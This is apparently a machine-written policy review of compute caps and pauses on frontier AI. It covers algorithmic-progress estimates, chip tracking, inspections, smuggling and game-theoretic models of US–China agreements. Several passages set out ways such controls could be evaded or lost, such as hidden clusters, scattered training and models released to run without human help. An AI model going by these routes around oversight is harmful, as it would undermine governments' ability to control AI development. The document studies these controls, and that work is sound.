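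An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about its fractional compute cap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a reading of the bill, also expects opponents to call the bill regulatory capture, meaning a law that protects the leading companies from competition, but replies that its restrictions apply only to those companies. The $1 billion threshold supports this reply, since a smaller rival below it could do as much research as it liked.

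Others distrust the companies that are asking for limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower one. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine, and that there was "zero chance" of one because Elon Musk would never agree. According to Karpf, Musk did respond favourably to Amodei's September essay, but his response did not commit him to slowing down. These objections apply more to voluntary limits than to legal ones, which would bind companies whatever their motives.

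A federal law could also override California's. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would block state laws on AI model development for three years in favour of a federal framework. Amodei opposes such broad preemption. He argues that federal rules should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

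The table compares these designs with caps on parameters and training compute.

| Limit | What regulators measure | What the limit forbids | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter cap | Adjustable numbers in a model | Models above a set size | Developers can use more data, reuse parameters or let models reason for longer |
| Training-compute cap | Operations used to train a model | Runs above a set number of FLOP | Better methods achieve more with the same compute, and experiments below the limit continue |
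| R&D compute cap | Share of a developer's compute used to improve models | Research above that share | Developers can mislabel research, move it elsewhere or expand their total compute |
| Waiting period | Time since a model was last trained | Use of a new model for AI research | Older models, exempt models and outside firms can continue the research |
| Perplexity limit | Error in predicting a shared set of unseen text | Models that predict better than the limit | Post-training continues, and developers can make a model's score look worse |
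| Limit on capability growth | Change in test scores over time | Progress above a set rate | Tests may miss dangerous abilities, and developers can hold scores down |

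## Algorithmic progress under a fixed limit

How long a FLOP limit remains effective depends on how fast methods and data improve, and on whether the limit slows that improvement.

### Estimates of the rate

Researchers usually measure this improvement by the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. The best-known estimate, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) gives the study's result as a halving of the necessary pretraining compute every 8.4 months, which is slightly less than threefold a year. The study left out post-training and ended before the first reasoning models.

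Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of capability. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing large and small models from the same generation of Meta's Llama, which share methods and data, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The three Llama generations gave different values of k, and the possible yearly factors ranged from 1 (no progress) to 50.

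As a check, Ho and colleagues also looked directly at how much compute the most efficient models used at each level of capability. That amount fell by a median factor of about 10 a year, but the estimates ranged from 2 to 400, and they called this method "quite unreliable".

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) relies mainly on the direct method. Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, took an index that averages ten benchmarks and tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each score. From 2023 to 2025, that compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by nearly 60-fold a year in an average weighted by Scher's judgement of the data. Scher's best guess for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

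The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outscored the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But it cost more to run because it reasoned at length before answering and so used many more tokens.

Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy group GovAI, pooled four estimates and got a much lower figure, 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight went to an estimate of how fast the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond had fallen. Tadepalli wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so the compute needed to run models mattered more than the compute needed to train them.

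| Estimate | What falls | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, data to 2023 | Pretraining compute | about 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pretraining compute | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Mostly pretraining compute | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, data from 2023 to 2025 | Mostly pretraining compute | 16 to 60-fold | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 |
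| Tadepalli, pooled | Mostly inference compute | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, reviews most of these estimates. Its writer guessed that algorithmic progress is about tenfold a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, and admitted that this guess might change from day to day.

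### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from asking two different questions: how fast developers match a capability that somebody has already reached, and how fast better methods improve the most capable models when compute stays the same.

Catching up is probably faster than getting there first. A developer that is behind knows the goal is possible, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can use the leader's model to write training data. The Epoch AI post gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. But this method requires a stronger model to learn from, so it helps the leading developer much less.

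Scher's figures measure how quickly models catch up with stronger ones that already exist. They fit the early years of a cap well, because proposals such as MIRI's would leave existing large models in use, and developers could learn from them unless inspectors refused to approve the training data. Once capped models had caught up with the best existing ones, they would have no stronger model to learn from, and progress would depend on the slower rate at the frontier. Nobody can measure that rate directly, because it would mean training today's largest models with methods from several years ago.

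How important better methods appear also depends on the capability chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that they look unimportant when the target is easy, because early models could have reached it with somewhat more compute. If the target is hard, early models might have needed an impossible amount of compute, so better methods look responsible for nearly all of the progress.

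The direct method is also sensitive to individual models. At one score on Scher's index, the compute needed seemed to fall 30,000-fold a year. The trend line started with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less, although methods had not become ten times better in that week. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

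Readers gave other reasons to think Scher's rate is too high. Newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models reach high scores partly by using more compute after training. Yet one of these critics forecast a 13-fold fall on the same index for the next year, not far from Scher's 20.

The 2024 study has problems that could bias its estimate in either direction. It assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to the Epoch AI post, correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in 2026, warns against being reassured that three well-known estimates agree on a three- or fourfold gain a year. Two concern training and one concerns running a model, and the post attributes most of the reduction in running costs to distillation.

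Some evidence suggests that a fixed limit could be more effective than any of these rates imply. For *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues collected scores for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. They fitted a curve for the highest scores that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, then tested it on later models. On four of six benchmarks, the old curve still fitted the new models to within 2 per cent. In mathematical reasoning, the best scores at a given amount of compute kept rising. A training-compute cap might therefore stall some abilities for years while mathematical reasoning kept improving, and it would do less to delay AGI if AI research depends more on abilities of the latter kind.

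### How long a fixed limit would bind

Suppose the best model at the start of a cap took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is 500 times lower. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, developers can rebuild that model within the limit after t years, where:

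r^t = 500, so t = ln 500 / ln r

By this calculation, matching a model that already exists takes 5.7 years if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, 2.7 years at 10-fold and 1.5 years at 60-fold. If AGI needs ten times more effective compute than that model, it takes another 2.1 years to reach at the slowest rate, one year at the middle rate and about seven months at the fastest.

A government could lower the limit to compensate, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. To stay as strict as on the first day, the limit L has to fall as fast as methods improve, so that L × r^t stays equal to the starting limit L₀:

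L = L₀ / r^t

The table applies this to a starting limit of 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows when the limit would be low enough for a single H100, running at half its peak speed, to reach in a year.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Time to close a 500-fold gap | Limit must halve every | Limit after three years | One H100 reaches the limit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6.8 years | 9.1 months | 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP | after 4.5 years |
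| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | after 3.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 3.6 months | 10^21 FLOP | after 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 2 months | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP | after 1 year |

If methods improved 10-fold a year, a limit would be ten times too loose by its first review, even with yearly reviews as in Miotti and Wasil's treaty. Officials would also have to guess the rate of improvement. After three years, the limit that suits 3-fold yearly progress is 8,000 times higher than the one that suits 60-fold progress, so a wrong guess could make the limit far too loose or far too strict.

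A falling limit also forbids more and more ordinary work. If the limit fell 10-fold a year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP within two years, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no permission. Students and small companies would then need permission for runs that are now routine.

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that limits on compute can work only for a time, because better methods will make dangerous training possible on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, the limits would probably become unworkable.

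### Would a limit slow the discovery of better methods?

All of these calculations assume that methods keep improving at the same rate under a limit. But researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a limit might slow the improvement too.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used, then added up the compute in the experiments from the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics chips. That is about 1/25,000 of MIRI's limit for one training run.

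Barnett then asked how many of the 36 improvements researchers could have found under each of two caps, one on the total operations a researcher may use in a given period and the other on the speed of the chips a researcher may own. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a model. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

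The compute used to develop new methods is rising, though. Among improvements that needed more than a negligible amount, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. If this continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level could start to limit algorithmic progress.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that a discovery built on, later tests on larger models, post-training, and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI. Discovery could therefore take more compute than the totals suggest. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop the bad ones sooner, and look for methods suited to small models, which weaken a cap the most.

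### Methods that work only at large scale

A discovery that takes little compute to make can still need a great deal of compute before it becomes useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without various improvements. It compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, the networks most language models used before 2017. At the smallest scale, all the improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8. The 2024 study had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

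To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. They extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers;
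- 3.7-fold from the better balance of parameters and data that the Chinchilla team introduced;
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted.

Efficiency gains multiply, so their shares of the total are best measured with logarithms. By that measure, 88 per cent of the total came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as compute grows. Much of the progress that researchers attributed to many new ideas may therefore have come from these two, which became more valuable as companies spent more on compute.

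A fixed limit would stop that growth. The remaining 2.6-fold gain over eleven years is about 9 per cent a year, and closing a 500-fold gap at that rate would take about 70 years. Gundlach and colleagues add that a limit could also slow discovery, because a method that matters at large scale may look useless in a small test.

Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The team estimated from published work that methods that depend on scale, mainly the Transformer and its descendants, gave a gain of 10 to 50-fold or more. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed to offer little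 when its inventor tested it on small models in 2019, but later became important in large ones.

The economist Tom Davidson objected that researchers can often predict from small experiments what will work in large ones. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s. If both are right, a limit probably has to cover experiments of this size to slow discovery much. The MIRI draft would require approval for many of them, but a cap on single large runs would not restrict them.

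DeepSeek-V3 is an example of progress with restricted hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters took 30.8 million on faster H100s. DeepSeek made up much of the difference with better methods. But Josephson points out that the most valuable of these methods work best at large scale, and training the model still took several times more compute than MIRI's limit would allow.

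The evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale is thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and they extended their results over about five orders of magnitude, which the Epoch AI newsletter calls "heroically extrapolating". The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and nearly everything developers have since learned about reinforcement learning.

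Even if the result is right, it supports a low limit much more than a high one. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is nearly 80 times the compute level at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated the 3,360-fold gain, so developers could still get all of that gain under the limit. The limit would block only methods that need even larger runs, and nobody knows how much future progress will come from those.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the extreme case with a simple model. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the available methods. Capability is T × A until A reaches T, after which better methods add nothing. In this model, if compute is capped, even a brilliant automated researcher can't raise capability above T². But Cunningham and colleagues note that developers facing a lasting limit might turn to methods that make better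 use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### Better data and better experiments

The Transformer and Chinchilla results concern the design of models, but much of the recent improvement may come from data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, which trained mostly on random web pages, with Qwen3, which trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure material such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't measure that knowledge. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes small experiments that varied the model recipe from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, and the data from a 2019 collection of pages linked on Reddit to carefully filtered web text from 2025. Better data accounted for most of the improvement.

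The Epoch AI newsletter post also favours better data as an explanation for why models improved a lot over the past year without much growth in training compute. This makes a fixed limit look weaker, because a developer can clean text, write exercises and build practice environments for reinforcement learning without a larger training run. Better data may also help more at larger scales, but researchers have not measured how much more.

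AI can also reduce the compute needed for discoveries. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate that would multiply it by 16 in a year.

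In Barnett's data, the compute used to develop new methods grew only 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, a company with a fixed allowance for experiments could make discoveries faster each year, which would weaken a cap on R&D compute as well as a cap on training runs. Eight tasks and less than a year of results are weak evidence for that forecast. A method that shows its value only at large scale would also still need a large run, however well the company chose its experiments.

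### Restrictions on research

Because better methods can make a compute limit ineffective, some supporters of such limits, including PauseAI and MIRI, would also restrict research into those methods or its publication. Barnett argues that compute caps need accompanying legal frameworks and that safer development is probably worth some loss of speed, but concedes that such restrictions would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks.

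Tadepalli suggests a more specific target, the efficiency with which models run. In Tadepalli's model of automated research, progress can accelerate by itself, with no new chips or staff, only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets out of each chip both grow fast enough. Recent data suggest that the share of tasks is growing easily fast enough, while efficiency is close to the threshold. Each doubling of total research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and a self-sustaining acceleration needs more than 2 times. In the model, holding the gain to 2 times or less per doubling would prevent the acceleration, however capable AI became.

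On Tadepalli's central estimate, this would mean reducing the returns to research by only about 6 per cent. But the estimate is far too uncertain to regulate by. The true returns could be less than half or more than twice the estimate, and a regulator could not tell whether a company was just above or just below the threshold. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and the possibility that AI becomes better than people at choosing research directions, the ability *TasteVal* measures.

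A ban on research into better methods would be harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs. An inspector can look for a data centre with 10,000 chips, but half of the improvements in Barnett's list needed eight or fewer. A government would have to monitor researchers, their code and their publications to find such work.

The law would also have to define which research it forbids. Barnett's list includes methods for splitting text into tokens, saving memory and filtering data, all of which programmers use for many harmless purposes. If Millidge is right that most progress comes from data, a ban on new model designs would miss most of it, and a ban on improving data would also cover everyday work in universities, publishing and software companies.

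## Enforcement, hidden computing and rival states

A government can enforce a limit on AI training most easily through chips, because few companies can make the ones that frontier models need. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them. Two or three companies dominate the production of the fast memory attached to each processor, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues describe this supply chain in the notes to MIRI's draft treaty and add that China is building its own.

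### From the chip factory to the data centre

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop training runs above a limit. One of them works for PauseAI. The controls fall into three groups:

- **Hardware.** A chip could stop at a ceiling on operations, need a licence to keep working, connect only to a fixed set of other chips, or run only approved models.
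- **Tracing.** Governments would keep a global registry of chips, record each change of owner and check who the buyers are.
- **Law.** Export controls and production quotas would limit who can get chips and how many exist.

Each control needs a rule, a way to enforce it and a way to check compliance afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, where the tax code sets what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors later look for evasion. They concede that some controls, especially those in hardware, are not ready to use.

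MIRI's draft treaty relies on inspectors at first, because Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chip-based controls that could withstand tampering by a government. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their plan's mechanisms from earlier work by MIRI researchers, so the two plans are not independent evidence that enforcement is possible.

Under the treaty, inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to its installation in a data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could usually sell chips to each other, but selling chip-making equipment would require the consent of both the United States and China. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that acquired a factory and then left the treaty could keep making them for much longer.

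Chips already in use are harder to control. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared site and submit a register with the chips' serial numbers, which it would then update every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find from its buildings and electricity use, and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would need sales records, compulsory reporting and informants to find clusters near the treaty's limit of 16.

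Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training than when they run a finished model, so slow cables between them would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Reinforcement learning makes this distinction less clear, because much of the training consists of running the model on practice problems. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If none of this gave enough confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

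A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to grant access, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence services. Still, inspections would be least reliable against the two countries most able to build AGI.

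Governments could also watch AI researchers and engineers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A secret project that recruited them might attract notice, and the treaty would offer asylum to anyone who reported it. These measures would help less if AI did most of the research.

### The Closing Window

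In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. Barnett sorts these into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware fails | none | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips |
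| Training limits stop working | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer reasoning replace large training runs | Training spreads over many small sites; restrictions on research fail | none |
| Dangerous models exist | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can run without human help | none | none |
| Politics prevents restraint | none | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters violations |

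The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and some are debatable. For example, Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but also writes that their widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Still, the general pattern is plausible, because a government can change a law or rejoin a treaty but cannot make people forget a better algorithm or prove that every copy of a model is gone.

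Barnett considers training much easier to restrain than inference, mainly because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and a developer could not prove to a rival state that none remained. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Once a model can do AI research, its owner can also use it to find better algorithms without another large training run.

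MIRI's plan therefore depends on stopping before anyone trains such a model. Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem enough to advance work towards superintelligence much. That judgement is harder to defend after the *TasteVal* results, so a treaty might already have to monitor how models are used as well as how they are trained. Barnett also warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

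### Smuggled chips and scattered training

Chip smuggling would weaken a cap because smuggled chips often lack the sales records that investigators would use to find them. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that US prosecutors unsealed an indictment in December 2026 alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on behalf of the company Megaspeed conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. If the allegation is true, export controls failed to stop the servers, although investigators later traced them. Enforcing a training cap requires faster detection than a criminal case does, because a developer could finish training before prosecutors acted.

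Scher and colleagues argue that registering new chips and waiting for the old ones to become a small share of the total would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the world's computing. Most AI chips are in large American data centres, but Barnett notes that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

A developer might also spread one training run over many sites that are each too small to need monitoring. MIRI estimates that one cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Ten such clusters would need 73 days if they could work together without losing speed. In practice they would lose some speed because the connections between sites are much slower than those inside a data centre, but AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the loss.

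Barnett suggests several responses, including lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, having internet providers search for suspicious data traffic, and having intelligence agencies investigate. Lowering the size limit would bring more ordinary owners under surveillance, and a skilled developer might disguise the traffic. MIRI's treaty would also ban research into distributed training that could bypass monitored sites.

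### If only one company or country slows down

The most common objection to a national limit is that it would give a rival the lead. This is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause. Scher and colleagues partly agree, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. They argue that much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States, so China would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. They also note that American companies are not secure against theft by a foreign state. If China can steal a superhuman model soon after an American company builds it,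 the United States gains little by racing ahead. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns the argument about copying into a formula. G is the capability gap when the leading country stops, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The time it takes to catch up is:

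T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

A follower learns quickly from the leader while the gap is wide, but more slowly as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. A follower that starts six months behind therefore takes more than six months to catch up. Without copying, a follower that had been keeping pace would catch up in six months. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated that the AI Futures Project's 12-month catch-up time implies that about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. Nobody has measured the true share, so the model does not confirm the 12 months.

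Gan then compared limits that the leading country might adopt while the follower kept racing. The table gives the probability of a global catastrophe in the model. The model assumes a 75 per cent probability for one country developing at full speed.

| Policy in the leading country | If the danger ends when one country finishes | If it continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 99% |
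| 12-month pause, with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Waiting period before new models may do research | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The waiting period and the risk ceiling reduce the danger from the leading country's own models. But they slow its progress most at the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. A cap on research compute spreads the delay more evenly. California's SB 27 would combine such a cap with a waiting period, a combination Gan did not test.

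The percentages are illustrative, and the gap between the two columns matters more than any single number. The middle column assumes that the first country to build AI better than human experts in every field can somehow end the danger from the other country. Without that assumption, one country's restraint achieves little on its own in this model.

Competition also weakens restraint by a single company. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies in one country that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total risk. A company accepts the month only if:

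V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly rate at which future profits are discounted. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's values, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 50%, or about 8.3 per cent. A rule that bound all three companies would not change which of them won, so together they would accept the delay if V were at least 0.25 per cent.

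In the model, the racing companies take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. They take 69 months under the common rule that best serves their joint interests. If only one company slows to the pace of that rule, its rivals cut the share of compute they use for research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. Gan chose the parameter κ to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model explains that speed but doesn't predict it.

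Gan's model supports laws over voluntary promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. The model does not cover rival states, which have no government above them to impose a common rule.

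### How long a joint pause could hold

An agreement between two countries has to make cheating unattractive to both. Gan's model of such an agreement starts with each country's payoff, which is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it secretly advances without being stopped. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

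p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32 per cent. The amount of monitoring needed depends on how long the other country has to respond before the cheater catches up. In Gan's example, a follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. Two years into the pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months.

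As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. In the example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Doubling the cost of monitoring would make the agreement impossible from the start, while halving it would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8 of the planned three-year pause. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and could verify it, the agreement would last until month 25.5. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

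Gan says the payoffs are not based on evidence, so none of these dates is a forecast. More generally, Gan finds that growing stocks of chips can undermine an agreement even if both countries obey it. MIRI's draft would partly address this by letting the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. In Gan's equations, the time to respond would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. Better algorithms found in secret could still shorten that time.

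The standard for deterrence is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Governments that feared extinction would probably want a much lower chance of successful cheating, which would require much more monitoring. Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring, but inspections can also expose military secrets, which some scholars think is why arms control treaties are rare. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted hundreds of inspections under the START nuclear treaty.

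Gan's agreement depends on the threat that if one country cheats, the other will start racing again, and fear of AI can also weaken that threat. When Gan replaced the chosen risks with the much higher ones from the rest of the model, racing at the start of the pause became so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation. The agreement became workable only after six months of safety research, and only until month 10.4. MIRI's treaty relies instead on the threat of sanctions and, ultimately, action to disrupt the project. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would also be worried enough to carry out that threat.

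### What one state can do alone

The United States could cap its own companies' research compute, delay their use of new models or forbid larger training runs without anyone else's consent. Lifland and colleagues think such limits could gain at most a year or so unless China regulates too, and that the United States could lift them if China were about to overtake it. These temporary limits would be more useful if the companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

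A single state can also prepare for a later agreement with little harm to its AI industry. Barnett recommends that governments find existing stocks of chips, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing from large data centres instead of owning chips. Export controls on chip-making equipment would help keep production in a few countries, where inspectors could monitor it.

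A cap meant to last for many years needs the participation of both the United States and China, as do lasting limits on chip production, research into better algorithms and the use of dangerous models. Otherwise, either country could continue work that the other had banned. Lifland and colleagues would also require companies to publish all their AI research, but only if both countries agreed to do the same, since an American requirement alone would give American methods to China.

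Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, even if the United States and China both enforced a cap, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two countries to be able to bring in nearly all the others through sanctions or access to chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but could not easily sign as a state, might accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

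The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two countries are still competing for supremacy in AI.

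## How much time a limit would buy

Even a limit that every country obeyed would slow AI progress without stopping it. If progress becomes N times slower, then:

delay = (N − 1) × the time that was left

A limit that makes progress three times slower would delay AGI by one year if AGI were otherwise six months away, and by six years if it were three years away. Forecasters who agree on the slowdown can therefore still disagree widely about the delay, because they expect AGI at different dates. Estimates of the slowdown come from models of how capability depends on compute.

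### If compute grows more slowly

METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute developers used also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how the horizon would change if compute grew more slowly.

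Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of the methods A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how methods improve. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and k is a constant:

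dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The result follows in three steps.

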